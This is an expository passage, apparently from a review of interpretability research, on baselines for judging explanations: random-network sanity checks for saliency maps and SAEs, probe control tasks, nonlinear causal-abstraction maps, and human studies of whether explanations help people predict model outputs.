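Comparing an explanation with one from an untrained network is an older idea. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied it to pictures that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much the score $S$ for a class would change with a small change in each pixel:

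$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

If the score is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so replacing the weights with random numbers changes the map completely. Other methods modify the gradient to get cleaner pictures. For example, guided backpropagation discards negative values as it goes backward through the layers.

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the targets of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so a map that explains what a network learned about digits or clothes should look different for it than for a network trained on the correct targets.

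The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained model. A viewer could easily mistake a crisp outline of a bird for evidence of what the classifier had learned about birds.

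For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated gradients, which multiplies an averaged gradient by the image, still showed the bird's outline after they had randomized several layers. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, became scrambled almost immediately. The method therefore looked insensitive to the weights when the comparison ignored signs and very sensitive when it included them.

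Later work found problems with the tests themselves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the target. In trained networks, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation's earlier failure may therefore have been partly due to the images, since a good map and an edge detector can highlight the same pixels when a picture contains only one object.

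Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a useless method can get the best possible result. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method produces fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero. The maps then look as different as they can, and the method passes easily. Gradients in this kind of network resemble noise, which could explain part of their success.

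Binder and colleagues also point out that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the water in a photograph of a fish, the upper layers can't either, so the water should be dark in the maps from both before and after randomization. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, even the outputs stayed correlated after one layer was randomized. When they instead blurred parts of the image and measured how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

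They criticize the use of these tests to rank methods. A map that stays the same when the whole network is randomized still can't help anyone debug what the network learned.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought this comparison to SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

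- the ordinary trained model
- the same model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same again, but keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output)
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model receives new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that "Monday" has a different vector every time it appears

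For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features and was scored with the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that the model rates a text with correctly marked tokens above one with incorrectly marked tokens, and guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. The random networks' explained variance and other reconstruction measures also tended to be closer to the trained networks' than to the control's. The detection test gave similar results, as did SAEs trained on ten times as much text. Chen's finding that the marks in fuzzing tests can reveal the answer probably doesn't explain the overlap, because the noise control scored near chance on the same test.

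Heap and colleagues' explanation starts from the text itself. Language may already have a sparse structure, since any particular word or topic is absent from most sentences. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, $a = Ds + \text{noise}$, where $s$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wa = (WD)s + W\cdot\text{noise}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $s$ are active, so an SAE can still find them. A random network also gives "Monday" the same embedding every time, so one of the SAE's features can respond to "Monday", and the label "Monday" will be correct.

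Real networks also have nonlinear layers, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks that included them. An SAE could often reconstruct the outputs with few active features more easily than the inputs, even when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

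One of their measures did separate trained networks from random ones. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that responds only to "Monday" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers combine tokens into more abstract features. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

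Entropy could not replace the interpretability score, though. The noise control had high entropy in every layer because its features did not respond consistently to particular tokens. High entropy suggests an abstract feature only if a label also predicts when the feature is active.

Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could use interpretability scores to distinguish trained one-layer language models from random ones, which fits the result for small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. A random network does not produce a feature for a knight fork, perhaps because a fork is a relation between several pieces and no single token reveals it.

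### What a tie can and cannot prove

If a random version scores as high as the real one, a high score proves less, just as it does when shuffled labels score as high as the real ones. The random version's labels may still be right, since "Monday" can correctly get a high score on the fuzzing test even in a random network.

A tie in scores also doesn't show that the trained network's features are artifacts, because two SAEs can have the same average score even if one finds mostly single words and the other finds abstract topics. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

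Some results look like ties only because the measurements are imprecise. In the table of frozen SAEs, causal editing scores were 0.720 with full training and 0.728 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Each is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.049 and 0.038. A 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.1 in each direction, so either SAE could be clearly better. Korznikov and colleagues tested 30 such comparisons across three layers and two architectures. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for one-feature probing and in 20 for causal editing. Training therefore does make a difference, although frozen SAEs do nearly as well in many of these results.

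A measure can also detect one kind of randomness and miss another:

| Measure | With random parts in the SAE | With a random network |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Lower in all 30 comparisons | Often similar |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 for the best frozen version, against 0.90 | Overlapping in the largest model, lower in the smallest |
| Entropy over tokens | Not tested | Lower, without the rise in later layers |

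Explained variance measures how well the SAE fits its data, but those data can come from a network that has learned nothing. Researchers therefore need both comparisons to claim that an SAE found learned features.

### Probes trained on random targets

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy might come from what it learned rather than from what the network represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "the" as a number. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

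Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real targets} - \text{accuracy on control targets}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, much smaller | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but could memorize nearly all of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy, while dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on, one probe did slightly better on the random targets (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

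Selectivity can also distinguish a trained network from an untrained one when probes are about equally accurate on both. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing individual words.

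By subtraction, accuracy on random tags must have been 65.2% for ELMo and 75.7% for the untrained network. That difference accounts for 10.5 of the 10.8 points by which ELMo's selectivity is higher. Almost all of ELMo's advantage therefore comes from its activations making individual words harder to identify. This fits Hewitt and Liang's reading, but it also means that accuracy on the control task depends on the network as well as the probe.

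*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This was the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although other evidence in the study suggested that the method was the most selective. Random tags cannot be part of what a network learned about grammar, but they are easier to learn from a network that represents word identity clearly.

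Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of restraining probes at all. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and the activations $R$, which is how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average prediction error in the same units. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can find, however complex. Under this definition, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information in the activations.

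But Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that, under this definition, if a network gives every sentence its own set of activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. An untrained network that keeps sentences distinct would therefore do as well as a trained one. People presumably want to know how easily the information can be extracted, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that this needs a more formal definition. Selectivity is one rough attempt to measure it.

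Their own baseline keeps the real targets and simplifies the activations. A control function $c$ replaces each word's activations, which depend on the sentence, with a fixed vector for that word. The gain from context is then

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))$$

For parts of speech, activations from the language model BERT beat this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, they beat it in every language, but contained at most 12% more information than the baseline. Pimentel and colleagues consider part-of-speech labeling a poor test of what a network encodes about sentences, because most words nearly determine their own part of speech. The estimate compares two imperfect probes, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that its error is small only if both fit their data about equally well.

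Although the two groups disagree, both try to subtract what a probe could achieve by recognizing individual words. The same approach works for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real targets among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

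*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This inference is reasonable if the control task captures the relevant shortcut. High selectivity still does not show that the network uses the property, because a probe reads activations without changing them.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

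Causal methods change the activations, as Huang and colleagues did when they replaced neurons' values with values from another sentence. Researchers use the same kind of swap to test whether a network follows a certain algorithm and stores one of its intermediate variables somewhere in a layer. If it does, swapping the stored value should change the network's answer just as changing the variable would change the algorithm's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two answers agree.

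In one example, the first sentence of the prompt introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, who have found a mango. The second sentence breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm's variable records whether the second sentence starts with the first or second name. Copying in the opposite value should change the answer to "Kristi".

The variable may not correspond to any particular neurons, so researchers first pass the activations through an alignment map $\phi$, swap part of the result, and then apply the inverse map to return to ordinary activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task perfectly. The theorem's most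 important further conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible answer.

Those two conditions show roughly why the theorem holds. Each input produces distinct activations, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's variable and store it in the part that the researcher will swap. After the swap, the inverse map can choose activations that make the later layers give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the map did. Something similar can happen with random concept layers in image classifiers, since a trained final layer can undo them.

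In experiments, the maps could align the algorithm with networks that could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about the mango. With a nonlinear map, randomly initialized models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. On a simpler task, judging whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, a small random network exceeded 80%.

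In practice, one algorithm for the simpler task stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small to learn it. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it.

Trained and random networks scored differently again when the map had to be linear. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress during training and came close to perfect only at the end, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps also showed where information was, because their accuracy on the simpler task dropped in the third layer. Nonlinear maps did well in every layer, so they could not be used to locate the information.

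Testing on new material also helps. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low on sentences containing names it had not seen in training. It had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the variable.

Neither remedy is fully principled. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they too may perform part of the computation. A linear map will also miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store variables nonlinearly, but it reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. The linear restriction therefore has some empirical support for language models, but a researcher who relies on it assumes part of what the experiment might have shown.

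## Do labels and explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Labels and explanations sometimes help people predict what a model will do, though only experiments with people can show this. In one study, explanations raised people's accuracy at predicting an image classifier's output from about 63% to 84% on one task, but made no measurable difference on another.

### Tasks and control groups

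The most direct test is forward simulation, in which people study examples and then predict the model's outputs on new ones. A single feature doesn't produce a final answer, so researchers instead ask people to pick the image that activates it more strongly, point to where it is active in a new image, or describe what it responds to.

People can score well on these tasks without an explanation, by learning from the examples or by guessing that a classifier will call a wolf a wolf. Let $A_E$ be the accuracy of people who saw explanations and $A_0$ the accuracy of people who saw the same examples without them. A third group sees a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model, and has accuracy $A_P$. There are then two gains to report:

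$$\text{gain over no explanation}=A_E-A_0, \qquad \text{gain over placebo}=A_E-A_P$$

If an explanation helps, $A_E$ should exceed both $A_0$ and $A_P$, because either gain can be misleading if reported alone. Explanations might make people look longer at the examples, which could raise $A_E$ above $A_0$ even if their content is useless. A placebo should have the same effect on attention, so comparing $A_E$ with $A_P$ removes that effect. But a placebo can also mislead people, as the swapped labels did in the zebra example, and then $A_E$ would exceed $A_P$ even if the real explanation didn't help.

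### Before and after seeing an explanation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected 2,166 predictions of two neural networks' answers from 32 undergraduates. One network classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the network's answers on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the network's answer, then predicted the network's answer to an altered version of the input.

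The forward test used equal numbers of inputs that the network got right and wrong, so someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behavior around one input and lists the weights.
- Anchor gives a rule that makes the network's answer very likely whenever it applies.
- The prototype method shows the most similar of a set of known examples.
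- The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the answer.
- The composite combines all four.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns divide the same responses by type of test instead of by type of data.

| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
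| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, the one for LIME on income records and the one for the prototype method on the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, an average of one would reach the 5% level by chance. The 95% margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could also have missed real improvements.

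One of the failures shows why a true explanation may not help. Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive rating. In the altered review, this word was changed to "teary", along with some other changes, and the model rated it negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it could not help anyone predict the new rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

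Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had given its answer. On the movie reviews, these ratings had no clear relationship with accuracy. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite was among the highest-rated explanations, but its effects on accuracy were indistinguishable from zero.

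Hase and Bansal had every participant make the predictions without explanations first. Colin, Fel and colleagues object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) that people may improve simply through practice. Hase and Bansal's study also had no placebo group.

### What a placebo revealed

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 online participants to compare two models that predict Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. In each of ten rounds, participants saw explanations of both models and chose the one they expected to be more accurate. The New York model was the right choice because all the test listings were from New York. Some participants were given placebo explanations.

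The explanations were bar charts of how much each feature mattered. Some showed the weights of a simple linear model (ridge or lasso). Others showed SHAP values for a less transparent model, and the placebo charts showed random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Chart | Data with 19 features | Data with 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
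| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

With 27 features, participants scored almost 20 points above guessing when shown SHAP and 10 points above it when shown random charts, so SHAP's gain over placebo was 9.3 points. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although they had been told not to rely on this. That strategy would have been right in six of the ten rounds with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, close to the placebo scores.

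Ridge scored 13.5 points below the placebo on the larger set, so a real explanation can be worse than a meaningless one. However, the experiment had no group without charts, and participants chose between models, which someone might do well without being able to predict either model's output.

### The same explanations on three tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people online. After screening, each of their three experiments had about 240 participants, split into eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different saliency method. One control group saw no explanation, and the other saw a placebo heatmap of the regions that tend to catch the eye, calculated without the classifier.

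Participants went through three sessions, each with five training photographs followed by seven new ones. The new photographs had no heatmaps, because a heatmap can give away the classifier's answer. There were three tasks:

- predicting a classifier of huskies and wolves that relied on the background, such as snow
- predicting a classifier of leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart
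- predicting a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes

Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations:

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ examples with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after the same examples without them})}$$

They then combined the ratios from the three sessions into one Utility score. Asterisks mark scores significantly above that of the no-explanation group, whose score is 1 by definition.

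| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. In the last session, people who saw its heatmaps predicted 84.1% of the answers, compared with 62.9% without explanations and 61.4% with the placebo. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods on that task but tied for first on leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Results about heatmaps from one task may therefore not apply to others.

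Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help. The researchers removed the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell, counting a larger fall as more faithful. Across methods and tasks, this measure had a weak and possibly negative relationship with Utility. There were only 18 combinations of method and task, and the six for foxes showed no measurable benefit, so this is too little evidence to conclude that faithful heatmaps are less useful. But it is a good reason not to choose a heatmap for human use by this score alone.

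Colin and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps failed on foxes because they show which regions of an image affect the classifier's output, but not which features of those regions matter. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape or their color matters. The highlighted regions did look more alike across the two fox species than across the classes in the other tasks. But there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could also explain the result.

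### Meaningful and anonymous names

Words could supply some of this missing information. Tests with logic programs measure how names affect people more directly than tests with heatmaps do, because researchers can change the names without changing the logic.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, started from a criterion that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A learning system is "ultra-strong" if it can teach people what it has learned so that they perform better than people who studied only the data. Muggleton and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility as people's average accuracy when they classify new cases after studying it briefly. The program is both the model and the explanation, so the explanation matches the model exactly and any mistakes come from the reader.

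Their first experiment used 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each program defined a family relation called $p$. For example:

$$p(X,Y) \leftarrow p_1(X,Z),\; p_1(Z,Y)$$

If $p_1$ means "is a parent of", then $p$ means "is a grandparent of". Some students saw programs with the words "father" and "mother" and people's first names, while others saw the same programs with "q1", "q2" and two-letter strings instead. All of them answered seven questions about each of four relations and tried to say what $p$ meant.

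Muggleton and colleagues conclude that comprehension depends on whether names are anonymous as well as on the program's complexity. The same five researchers had reached this conclusion in *How does predicate invention affect human comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, 2017). Students who could say what $p$ meant also answered more of the seven questions correctly.

| Relation | Average score, correct meaning given | Average score, wrong meaning given |
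|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

These differences don't show that finding the name improved the answers, because stronger students may have done better at both. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, about a third made notes, and some of the notes showed that students had named the relations before answering the questions, without being told to.

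Names may matter less to skilled readers. In the pilot, 13 of the 16 students answered every question correctly, and most worked out the right names even from the anonymous versions. But the programs were only a few lines long and described families, a familiar subject. Working out the names of unlabeled features in a large network would probably be much harder.

An extra definition can also shorten a program. Defining a great-grandparent takes eight rules if each one spells out a sequence of fathers and mothers, but three if the program first defines "parent" as $p_1$. Students who saw anonymous names and answered the questions before naming the relation scored somewhat higher with the extra definition, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

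In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as fictional chemistry. Participants could not learn the relation from examples alone, but they could apply the rule a learning program had found. The explanation taught them something they did not get from the data, as Michie's criterion requires. Neural networks rarely come with such a short, exact rule.

### How many concepts can people handle?

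Explanations of image classifiers often use many concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier has 112 attributes, and Network Dissection compares features with about 1,200 concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested explanations with fewer concepts on 125 online participants. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example images for each type of scene.

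Participants in the concept groups marked which concepts were present in an image. A program then combined their answers into a score for each of four scene types, such as "bedroom". The predicted output was the type with the highest score.

| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognized | Predicted output correct | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
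| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the explanation gave the model's answer when every concept was marked correctly. So the wrong predictions in the concept groups came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that were not there. Because the program did the arithmetic, the experiment doesn't show whether people could have combined 32 weights themselves.

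The researchers recommend using at most 32 concepts. Their evidence for this limit is mainly participants' preferences. 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Participants were already worse at recognizing concepts with 16 than with 8, while their accuracy at predicting the model's outputs hardly changed. Limits of about five concepts per class, which researchers introduced to reduce leakage in bottleneck models, would also keep explanations within the 32-concept limit.

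The concept groups' advantage of 3 to 5 points over example images is too small to interpret. Accuracy varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the standard deviation is 25, the standard error of the difference between two groups of $n$ people is

$$25\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With about 31 people per group, this is 6.4 points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability would take nearly 400 people per group. A study with 30 people per group can detect an effect as large as Grad-CAM's on huskies and wolves, but it will usually miss a 5-point difference.

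### Predicting what activates a feature

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people understand individual neurons and channels ("units") in nine vision models. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. With photographs as the reference images, they scored around 80% for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor more training data raised these scores, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic reference images, which a program optimizes to activate the unit, helped participants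 less than photographs did.

These scores came from an easy version of the task, in which the new images were those in the whole collection that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested two of the models with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it was close to chance. People had evidently learned what activated the unit most strongly but not much about the rest of its behavior. A label written after seeing only the strongest activations could have the same weakness.

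In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) added a placebo condition to this task, replacing the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should reveal little about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 model and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still see the weakly activating images, so they may have worked out what the unit does not respond to and chosen the other option.

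Zimmermann and colleagues had reported accuracies of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the placebo scores puts ViT-B/32 ahead, with a gain of about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The placebo scores alone are uncertain by about 3 points, so this doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand, but it does show that ResNet-50's 3-point lead in raw accuracy was little evidence that ResNet-50 is.

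In their main experiment, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used two tasks instead of a choice between two images. They trained SAEs on six vision models and showed participants images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active. In the "where" task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. In the "what" task, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

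If $p$ is the share of the new heatmap's pixels at or below the value at the click, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the heatmap's average value, the score for a click is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100. Description match is CLIP's measure of the similarity between a description and the image regions that activate the feature, so a model takes the place of a human judge. Chance level for description match is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, and confidence is on a scale of 1 to 5.

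| Model | Where | Description match | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images for many uses. They all scored lower than ViT-B, a model of similar size trained to classify labeled images. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but did worst at locating them, so confidence would have been a poor substitute for measuring where people clicked.

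Features were easier to locate and describe in models whose features tended to activate in small, compact regions. The rank correlation between this tendency and how easy the features were to locate was 0.91. But the researchers studied only six models and examined several other properties, so it is far from certain that compactness made the features easier to locate or describe.

Random clicking wouldn't score exactly 50 on the "where" task. Averaging the formula over all pixels gives $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.40 (a score of 40) if the average activation is at the 70th percentile. People may also do better than random without understanding the feature, simply by always clicking on the main object. The researchers chose features that mattered to the classification of each image, and many of these are probably active on that object. Clicks from people who had seen no explanation would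 therefore be a better baseline.

### Three experts read an SAE's labels

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three interpretability researchers a tool for finding bad features and labels in an SAE with 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b, an open language model. For each feature, the tool could show texts that activate it, labels from three language models, and automated scores for those labels. Each expert spent about two hours and made between 138 and 168 judgments. A small classifier then extended these judgments to the rest of the features.

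One expert compared two features whose labels were each accurate when read separately. The first feature was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second was active only on "state". The comparison suggested that the SAE had split one spelling pattern in an arbitrary place. Someone who read the label "words starting with sta" would wrongly expect the first feature to be active on "state".

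The tool showed only eight texts per feature for this comparison, so the expert had to infer the exact boundary. Testing the label on texts chosen to fit it, as Huang and colleagues propose, would probably have exposed the exception.

The experts made little use of the automated scores. One ignored them, and another said they hardly affected any decision. The third checked them to confirm that labels were good, but never changed a judgment because of them.

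Kim and colleagues compared the experts' judgments with reference answers for 233 features. One of the researchers had prepared these answers with help from a language model. They scored the judgments by average F1 across five categories, such as "well explained" and "noisy". The experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65. After the classifier had extended them, each expert's full set of judgments scored 0.37 to 0.41, slightly higher than the 0.36 scored by a rule that used only automatic measurements.

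The rule and the experts made different mistakes. The rule recognized 10% of the features whose activating texts had no coherent pattern, and classed 58% of them as well explained. The experts recognized 67% to 87% of them in their full sets. But the rule found 77% of the arbitrary splits, while the experts found 23% to 44%. The reference answers reflect one researcher's view of the categories, so a different judge could change these percentages.

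The order in which people see labels and evidence may also matter. One expert read the summary "missing" before looking at the texts for a feature, found few matches, and decided that the label needed revision. The expert reversed this decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted", and also reversed decisions on two other features. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the labels and recommend showing the texts first.

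Three experts working on one SAE can show that such problems exist, but not how common they are or whether less experienced users would notice them. The study had no group that worked without labels, and nobody had to predict where a feature would be active in new text. One expert asked to type in text and see whether a feature was active, which would make it possible to test such predictions.

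## Can an explanation be clear to people and still misdescribe the model?

People can easily follow an explanation and still form a false belief about the model. In one experiment, a short set of rules matched a bail classifier's predictions in 98.2% of cases but left out race and gender, which the classifier used. Most of the law students who read the rules said they would trust the classifier.

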